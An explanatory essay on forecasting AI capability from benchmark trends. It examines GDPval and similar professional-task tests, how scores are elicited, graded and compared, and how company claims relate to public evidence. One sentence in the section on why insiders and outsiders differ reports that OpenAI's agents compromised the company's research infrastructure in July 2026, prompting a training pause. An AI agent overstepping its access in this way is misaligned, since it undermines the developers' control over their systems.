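# Forecasting AI Capability from Year-on-Year Benchmark Gains, and Weighing Companies' Internal Projections against Public Ones

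## What a benchmark forecast predicts, and who makes one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading the answers. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from successive models can be compared to measure progress. Benchmark forecasting tries to predict how models will perform next year from their scores last year and this year. Some benchmarks resemble school exams or programming puzzles. Professional-task benchmarks, such as OpenAI's GDPval, give models assignments from real occupations and compare the results with the work of human professionals. GDPval covers 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported that the best model had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, meaning that graders rated that share of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's.

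Forecasters usually have to predict the next score from past gains. Suppose the best model scored 30% on a test a year ago and the best model now scores 60%. Doubling again would give 120%, which is impossible. Adding another 30 points would give 90%, which is possible, but the two scores give no more reason to expect 90% than 75% or 97%. Even if 90% turned out to be exactly right, it would still be unclear whether models had become 50% better at anything, or whether an employer could give them the work that the test imitates. Much bad forecasting comes from treating evidence about scores, ability or usefulness at work as if it answered a question about one of the others.

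### The next score

The narrowest forecast predicts the next score on the same test, usually the frontier score, which is the best score achieved by any model released up to a given date. Its great advantage is that anyone can check the forecast when the date arrives. But two things besides better models can change the score or keep it from changing.

One is elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, time and computing power that testers give a model. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors, partly by converting them to images and inspecting those. The share of agents that inspected their work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. Some of any year's gain may therefore come from better elicitation, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that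 testers will keep finding such improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that test settings often differ from those in the AI products people use, so a score may reflect conditions that customers never encounter.

The other is saturation, the stage at which scores are so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Having almost doubled, the score could not double again however much models improved, because it cannot exceed 100%.

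Saturation also makes measurements less precise before scores reach the maximum. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026, the estimate at a 50% success rate was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes much of that width to a nearly saturated set of tasks. Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) considers adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task, to establish how long it takes a human, would require 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million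 dollars.

### The ability behind the score

Most people who ask for a forecast care about how capable models will be rather than about the test, and a score is only indirect evidence of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes two steps, from the measurement to the thing it measures, and from there to what people care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. Yet people routinely draw this conclusion about AI models. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, nor does 100% mean mastery, so a doubled score does not show that ability has doubled, and a score flattening near the ceiling does not show that progress has stopped.

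Lewis's argument leaves rankings mostly intact, but it casts doubt on any statement about size or speed, which are what forecasts are about. One response is to pool many tests, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does by combining benchmarks into one capability scale, so that no single ceiling decides the result. Pooling does not remove Lewis's second hop, because a tendency to score well across benchmarks is still not the same as being capable.

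It also assumes that a single number can capture the information. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tests this on 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The analysis first used a rule fixed in advance to look for hidden factors, which are patterns in which some scores rise and fall together. The economic benchmarks formed no factor of their own, which favours a shared ability. But when the analysis held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest, several factors predicted the economic scores better than a single index did. This was true with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single index did better with tree-based methods. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. On this evidence, a general index gives a reasonable first estimate of performance on economic tasks but is a poor substitute for measuring it directly.

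AI progress is also uneven across fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. The finding doesn't establish whether progress also sped up on work that is harder to check automatically, so a forecast that applies the programming trend to legal drafting, for example, assumes that it did.

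### Usefulness at work

A forecast can correctly predict a benchmark score but be wrong about how well models do the work being tested. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues, mostly reported faults, from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it. Even if a forecaster correctly predicted that models would score 60%, those models might not resolve 60% of such issues in practice.

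METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three of the projects without knowing whether a human or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated grader. METR had already adjusted this figure for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had in fact adopted. At that rejection rate, our forecaster's 60% falls to about 30%.

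If the gap were constant, a forecaster could just subtract it. But METR estimates that the maintainers' figure also rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points a year, though this difference is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. The study shows that passing the tests and being acceptable to a maintainer were different quantities, and that predicting one did not predict the other. It does not put a limit on what models can do. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, each had one attempt with no feedback, unlike human developers, and METR thinks better elicitation could fix many of the faults.

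The problem extends beyond software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmark results often overestimate practical usefulness in changing, real-world settings. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) attributes this partly to evaluators adopting convenient metrics without evidence that they track what matters, and mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting capability. For example, a tutoring system may help students finish exercises without helping them remember the material.

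Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into common products and when it measurably affects society. They imagine a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, so arguing about benchmark curves would not resolve their difference.

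### Outside forecasts and what companies supply

An external projection is a forecast made only from public evidence. Cotra made one in January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and continuing that trend would give just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent doublings looked faster, though not clearly, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Readers can reproduce every step and dispute the one judgement, which was how far to raise the median.

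Companies supply three different things, which readers often run together under the name of predictions.

An internal measurement is a developer's record of what its models already do inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures effort, and OpenAI warns that easily gathered figures can be hard to interpret. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) returned to how agents perform on different kinds of research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates: on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate doubled in seven months, but the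 October figure still describes performance in that month and doesn't predict later performance.

An internal projection is a developer's forecast of its own future models, made with evidence the public lacks. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028, because its research progress appeared to point that way. Outsiders cannot inspect that progress or redo the inference, and it is not obvious what would count as a very small discovery.

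A target is a capability that a company says it aims to reach by a date, without necessarily giving a probability. In its September post, OpenAI names an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as a target. The company might privately think this is 90% likely or 30% likely and adopt the target in either case. Targets can be deliberately ambitious, so treating 2028 as OpenAI's median forecast would attribute to the company an estimate it never gave.

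### Why the two sides can differ

Insiders see models before the public does. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release sooner, and Buck guesses that an insider's whole advantage is now about two and a half months of foresight. They expect this advantage could grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals.

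Private tests and records of internal use widen the difference, and they may stay private even after an outsider sees them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check them against that evidence. Even with access, the evidence was hard to interpret. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain how to put it together. METR's evaluators also work from public models, as is usual. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did so two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that these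 capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A company also knows about interruptions to its training plans. In July 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its staff could account for the delay immediately. An outsider extrapolating from past release dates would not have seen the pause in that data, and OpenAI's detailed figures on it appeared in September.

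Companies also have interests that may affect what they publish. OpenAI made its projection about discoveries in a post where it also argues that most developers, and almost all uses of current AI, should face little regulation beyond what already exists. That does not make the projection false. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that invest most heavily often make the boldest claims about timing, so their spending is weak confirmation of their forecasts. Firms may also spend because they fear a rival will get there first. Companies may hesitate to share measurements of AI-driven research that could attract regulators or harm their reputation. Because interests can lead companies either to make bold claims or to withhold data, a reader cannot correct for them by discounting every company figure by a standard amount.

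Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's own data, perhaps surprisingly, show agents handling far shorter tasks than outside extrapolations of METR's time horizons imply. This gap may come at least partly from the difference between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, because METR measures performance on a benchmark, while the companies recorded everyday research work.

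### The order of the work

The person with the doubled score first needs to know what the test's tasks are, who graded them, what elicitation was used, and how close the scores are to saturation. They then need to check the series of past scores, since results from different graders or set-ups may not belong on one trend line. After that they can extrapolate, though near the ceiling the choice of curve can matter more than the data. The result is a forecast about a test, which they have to compare with what models do in real work.

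It is best to write down a number from public evidence before considering company claims. The forecaster can then see how far a claim would move that number and judge whether the evidence behind the claim justifies so large a change. The track records of companies and outsiders then help set the width of the range. Finally, the forecaster records the forecast with a date, a probability and a named source that will settle it.

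## Checking what a professional-task benchmark measures

GDPval is a good benchmark to practise this checking on because OpenAI published its method and 220 of its tasks, and because AI companies still quote it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) found that GDPval and its derivatives were still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of new models more than a year after GDPval's release.

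### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. From each sector, they picked up to five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had the model GPT-4o label each task in O*NET, a US government database of what workers do, as digital or manual. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

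Under the 60% rule, GDPval includes some surprising jobs, such as registered nurses, who count as 81% digital, and recreation workers, who count as 62.5%. It covers only the desk work in such jobs, so a high score in nursing would reflect work such as writing care plans rather than hands-on care of patients. The 220 public tasks also sample only a small part of that desk work. They touch 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count.

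Professionals wrote the tasks from their own past work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable produced by a professional. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, about 30 per occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues graded models on the public set, which has only five tasks per occupation, too few to support a forecast about a single occupation such as accountants or pharmacists.

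OpenAI gives the average human time for a GDPval task as seven hours, but the times vary widely. For the public tasks, one table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5, with a range from half an hour to 100 hours. Another passage gives a mean of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours). Patwardhan and colleagues took these times from the task writers' reports, which reviewers checked. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so a 50% score on GDPval does not imply a time horizon of seven hours.

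### One task, from prompt to verdict

In one public task, the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where the concierge team handles reservations for new and prospective members who stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The model has to write a standard operating procedure for those reservations, as a branded PDF with screenshots that works both in print and on screen. It receives two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots. These files supply almost all the content, so the work is mostly organising it, laying it out and following instructions.

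A professional from the same occupation then sees the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from a human. The grader rates the model's version as better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and explains why in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times and had three graders judge each attempt, which gave nine judgments per task and 1,980 per model.

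Suppose the nine verdicts on the concierge task were three wins, two ties and four losses. The win rate would be 33% and the win-or-tie rate 56%. The choice between these measures can change how far apart two models look. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap was ten points by win rate and three by win-or-tie rate. Epoch AI charts the win rate by default on its GDPval page. Epoch's own reviewers, Brand and Burnham (2026), prefer the win-or-tie rate in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, because some tasks leave little room to improve on a good human deliverable.

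Preferring the win-or-tie rate is sensible, but it puts parity above 50%. If 20% of comparisons end in ties, a second professional as good as the first would win 40% and lose 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%, so a model at 50% would still be behind.

Graders also disagree with each other. Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Choosing randomly between win and loss would produce 50% agreement. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Averaging nine verdicts removes much of the random disagreement, but it can't remove a preference the graders share.

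The headline rate counts all losses equally, whether the model's work was slightly dull or dangerously wrong. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were catastrophic), and in 23% the expert thought the model had done better than the human.

### How much presentation counts

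Scores on GDPval varied widely by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the figures from a chart in the GDPval paper. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs, 48% on PowerPoint presentations and 50% on other formats. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text, 36% on Excel files and 49% on other formats.

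The Decoder suspects that neat layout and strong visuals win over graders even when the content is no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks cover different occupations and kinds of work, so they may be harder for models. A cleaner test would show graders the same content in plain and polished versions.

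Presentation is also part of the job in many of these tasks. The golf club wanted a branded PDF, and an ugly one would be worse work. But PDFs, Excel files and the "other" category make up over 80% of deliverables, so better formatting alone could raise the overall score considerably. The prompt that made GPT-5 inspect its files, which raised its score by five points, was largely about formatting. Someone forecasting the quality of legal reasoning should not count such a gain as progress.

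### From a score to a job

All GDPval tasks are one-shot, so the model gets one prompt, produces one set of files and receives no feedback. It cannot ask the golf club which booking software it uses, show a draft to a colleague or revise the document after a complaint. The tasks also begin after someone has decided what to produce. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

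The task writers also supply the context. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Graders rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified, meaning that they closely matched the clarity and detail expected in real work. The prompts may therefore resemble clear written assignments, but much of professional work consists of making an assignment that clear.

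Web access can also give models information that the professionals did not have. Brand and Burnham found that over half of GDPval tasks involve research, and that about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that attempts it in 2026 can look up what happened, so scores on such tasks can rise without any improvement in foresight.

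Someone also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, H the time a human needs for the whole task, and w the share of results good enough to keep. For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, R was 109 minutes and w was 39%. M was about four and a half minutes, so the model was 90 times as fast as the human if nobody checks its work. When the professional checks the work and redoes what isn't good enough, the total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

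If w rises to 74% and everything else stays the same, the score almost doubles and the speed-up becomes 1.85. Even at 100%, the speed-up would be only about 3.6, because the review takes 109 minutes however good the work is. Reviews may become quicker as people learn to trust a model, and the formula leaves out the damage from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses. Still, the calculation shows why a forecast of the score isn't enough to forecast the time saved.

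### Two other tests of professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, built mainly from work that freelancers on the platform Upwork had already done for clients. The researchers bought these projects with their briefs, input files and finished deliverables, and added some from elsewhere for a total of 240. They keep 230 of them private. The projects took humans 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. One public example, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took a reported 60 hours.

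Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The published score is the share of projects the AI completes at least as well as the freelancer, in principle the same quantity as GDPval's win-or-tie rate. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%.

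Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because the scores were so low. When 97.5% of the work fails, two people who each rejected that share at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The projects are real, but evaluators have to be able to judge the results in a web viewer, so the index leans towards design, video and audio and leaves out back-end programming. It also excludes projects that require interaction with people. Poor elicitation may have held down the early scores. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. The evaluators later improved both, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

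*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing emails, spreadsheets and reports. Their work became 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each, many of them irrelevant to any given task. In one short example, the model has to report a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. The arithmetic is trivial once the model has found the right two numbers.

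Professionals estimated that the 480 tasks take 1.82 hours on average. For a sample of 96 tasks, they estimated 1.70 hours, but people who had not written the tasks took 1.37. An AI model grades the answers against a rubric of about four criteria per task, and it matched human graders on 98.5% of the criteria checked. This makes grading cheap and consistent, but the rubric has to include everything that matters.

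The score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Flash led at launch with 24.0%, the share of attempts that met every criterion. On average, it met 39.5% of the criteria. Over eight attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 36.7% of tasks and every time on 13.4%. Vidgen and colleagues could have accurately used any of these four figures as the headline result, but an employer who needs reliable work would care most about the 13.4%.

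Scores also depend on the settings used. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents with older tools and default reasoning effort, and warns against comparing its scores with those on the public leaderboard, which uses newer tools and maximum reasoning effort.

### Three scores in one month

Brand and Burnham compared the three benchmarks in February 2026, when the best scores came from models released within a few months of each other.

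| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (public) | 1,320 (220) | 480 (480) | 240 (10) |
| Origin | Written by professionals from past work | Written by professionals around simulated projects | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 2 hours | About 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs |
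| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grader | Human experts | AI model with a rubric | Human evaluators |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | Meets every criterion | Acceptable to a client and at least as good as the freelancer's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Each of these tests plausibly measures professional work, and the scores range from 4% to 74%. Averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate of the share of professional work that AI could do that month.

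Task length alone doesn't explain the differences in scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet models scored far lower on it than on GDPval. Its cluttered files, all-or-nothing rubric and lack of web access may all contribute. Mercor also let task writers see leading models' answers as they worked and revise the tasks to make them harder, which may have lowered scores too. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects, but it also calls for 3D models, video and music, which AI models generally handled less well than text. To tell which of these causes matters, a forecaster needs results broken down by task length, format and type of failure, not just the three totals.

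### GDPx and tests built to be hard

The research firm SemiAnalysis launched *GDPx* in November 2026 as an answer to GDPval. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay for themselves. They therefore cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leave out government and real estate. *GDPx* has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist companies. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%, a gap equivalent to about two tasks.

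SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that the best models usually fail, so that there would be room to measure later ones, and a low first score mostly shows that it found them. The score doesn't mean that AI could do 12% of the valuable work in these fields. In finance and law, where grading is all-or-nothing by default, almost every model scored exactly zero. Safety filters, which block requests that might be dangerous, also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A blocked task shows that a customer can't get the work done with that model, but the model may still have the ability to do it.

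The low scores did not last long. By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) had reported a score of 19.3% for the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the scores may still track usefulness

Brand and Burnham know the limits of the three tests they reviewed, but still expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. They compare them to SWE-bench Verified, which covers software fixes, also a narrow slice of a job. Coding agents made execution faster, and programmers spent more of their time planning, delegating and checking, but they were not replaced. Brand and Burnham expect something similar in other professions as models saturate the three benchmarks, but they do not expect high scores to mean that AI can take over whole jobs.

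This argument relies on an analogy with a field where computers can check much of the work automatically, but it is still a good reason not to dismiss the scores. A model that can write the golf club's procedure from two Word files saves somebody some work, even if that person has to decide what to ask for and read the result. METR's study of code reviewers also fits this view, because acceptance rose along with the test scores, though apparently more slowly. A forecaster can reasonably expect a model with a higher GDPval score to be a more useful assistant, but needs other evidence to say how much more useful.

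### Questions to ask of any such test

1. Where did the tasks come from, and did anyone select them because models failed them? If so, the first scores will be low by design.
2. How long do the tasks take people? Ask for the median as well as the mean, and whether anyone timed the work or only estimated it.
3. What does the model receive that a worker would have to find out, and can it look up events that the worker could not have known about?
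4. Who grades the work, how often do graders agree, and how much does the score depend on format?
5. What counts as success? A tie, a single lucky attempt and a result that meets every criterion are different achievements. It also helps to know what a second competent professional would score, which may be well below 100%.
6. Which tools, time limits and safety filters applied?
7. Could the tasks or answers have reached the models in training? All of APEX-Agents is public, as are the GDPval tasks behind OpenAI's original results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, dropped its own version of GDPval from its main index in October and now bases 60% of that index on tests with private tasks or answers.
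8. What would a worker still have to do if the model scored 100%?

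## Assembling scores that can be compared over time

To extrapolate GDPval, a forecaster first needs past scores that all measure the same thing. The scores for OpenAI's main models come from the original paper and from the launch posts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | GDPval score | What it counts | Reasoning effort | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | Wins, perhaps with ties | No such setting | None |
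| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | Wins, perhaps with ties | Not stated | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | Wins and ties | "Heavy" | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Wins and ties | "xhigh" | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Wins and ties | "xhigh" | 82.3% |

The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from a table about time savings, where Patwardhan and colleagues count only wins in the win rate. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, which draws on a TechCrunch interview, reports 13.7% for GPT-4o's wins and ties combined. If both figures describe the same comparisons, graders almost never called a tie on GPT-4o's work. That is possible, since weak work mostly loses, but the figures may also come from different runs.

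The uncertainty about GPT-5's win-or-tie rate is small. The rate should lie between 39.0% and 47.6%, which is Claude Opus 4.1's rate and the best in the paper. BusinessGhana reports that GPT-5 scored nearly triple GPT-4o's 13.7%, which would put it below about 41%.

Mixing the two measures causes larger errors later in the series. Someone who took GPT-5.2's 50% from a chart of wins and GPT-5.4's 83.0% from OpenAI's table, which includes ties, would report a rise of 33 points in three months. With ties counted both times, the rise was 12.1 points.

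Some of those 12.1 points may come from a higher effort setting rather than a better model. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" but GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level in ChatGPT. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more effort raised the scores of o3 and GPT-5. The mismatch therefore probably favours GPT-5.4, but the published figures don't show by how much.

The last gain, 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, could be noise. If OpenAI kept the paper's design, with nine judgments on each of 220 tasks, the standard error of a score near 84% would be 0.8 points if the judgments were independent and 2.5 points if the nine judgments on a task always agreed. Scores for the Pro versions, which OpenAI sells for maximum performance, also suggest that small differences near the top mean little. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the standard GPT-5.2 by 3.2 points, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than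 their standard versions.

The table tracks OpenAI's standard models, not the best score from any company. Between August and December 2025, those models gained 31.9 points, while the best score from any company rose 26.5 points, from Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% to GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1%. A forecaster can use either series but has to use the same one throughout.

### When a developer stops reporting a test

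GDPval disappeared from OpenAI's launch tables after April. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), posted on 9 July, lists a rating from GDPval-AA, another organisation's version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch post, doesn't list GDPval or GDPval-AA.

OpenAI gives no reason in either post. The simplest explanation is that scores in the mid-80s left little room to show improvement. It seems less likely that OpenAI wanted to hide results where competitors scored higher, because the July table shows Claude Fable 5 slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, and the September table shows several Claude models ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a general index.

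Whatever the reason, without scores from the second half of 2026 it is harder to tell whether progress on GDPval was levelling off at 85% or continuing towards 95%. A curve may fit the five published scores well because the later ones are missing.

Developers also have good reason to fill launch tables with tests on which the new model improves a lot. For instance, OpenAI's September table includes AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, on which the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% in one generation. If companies drop tests once gains shrink, a forecaster who averages the gains in each new launch table will overestimate how fast scores rise on a fixed set of tests.

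When a test is discontinued, there are also no new scores to check a forecast against. Outsiders could grade new models on the 220 public tasks, but repeating the paper's 1,980 judgments would take experts roughly 2,000 hours per model. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader, but they do not consider it a full substitute for human experts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

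### GDPval-AA uses a different scale

Artificial Analysis avoids the cost of human graders by using AI models as judges. Its GDPval-AA uses the same 220 public tasks, but it compares models with each other and reports Elo ratings, as chess does for players. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Each model gets a code sandbox, web access and up to 250 turns to produce its files. One of three AI judges then compares two anonymous submissions and picks the better one or calls a tie. A statistical model converts the results into ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

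A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings. Under the usual Elo formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 had 1,493.7, so the formula predicts that judges would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 81% of the time. The gap between the two ratings does not measure how often either model beats a professional.

Version 2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, set human performance at 1000 on the scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1531, which by the same formula means it would beat the human about 95% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. Human experts had given it 84.9%, even with ties counted as full wins. The tasks were the same, so the gap must come from the judges, the tools and the method of turning comparisons into a rating. Converting a GDPval-AA rating into a percentage and adding it to the GDPval table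 would therefore be a mistake.

A model's rating can also change over time. In June, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,818, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,638 and GPT-5.5 at 1,531. In OpenAI's table three weeks later, also labelled version 2, the same models had ratings of 1,759.6, 1,600.1 and 1,493.7. A likely cause is that Artificial Analysis estimates all ratings together, so new opponents and comparisons shift the old ratings. Subtracting GPT-5.5's June rating from GPT-5.6 Sol's July rating gives a gain of 217 points, while using the July ratings for both gives 254.

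In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. No OpenAI model was in the top 15.

### One model, several scores

A change of settings can raise a benchmark score as much as a new model can. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. The same model scored 74.0% with a new option that keeps screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.4 then scored 75.0%, which is over ten points above the first GPT-5.3-Codex score but only one point above the second.

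Changes to prompts can have a similar effect. In OpenAI's March table, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer-service test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists the same model at 92.8%, because OpenAI had returned to the test's original prompts.

Scores for competitors change as well. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows, OpenAI's July post put GPT-5.6 Sol 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. In the September table, GPT-5.6 Sol's score was unchanged, but Claude Fable 5's had risen from 40.5% to 48.7%, cutting the lead to 4.9 points. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. Its September scores are the highest at any effort setting, which tends to raise scores because the best of several noisy results is partly luck.

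Revised tests cause the largest breaks in a series of scores. In April GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In July OpenAI reported a score of 72.5% for the same model on version 2 of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on version 2. A list that mixed the two versions would show a rise of 47.6 points in under three months, but the two models differ by only 10.5 points on version 2.

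### Training aimed at the test

A score can also rise because the developer trained the model for that kind of test. OpenAI writes that it focused particularly on GPT-5.4's ability to create and edit spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". GDPval tasks require the same kinds of files. Customers want them too, so the training is legitimate and the improvement is real, but the gain is weaker evidence about work that the training left out.

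GPT-5.4 scored 12.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval, but 5.0 points higher on OfficeQA, another professional test, and 3.5 points lower on FinanceAgent. These differences give some reason for caution, because they show that the gain on GDPval did not extend equally to office work in general. They don't prove that OpenAI aimed at GDPval, since the tests differ in content and difficulty.

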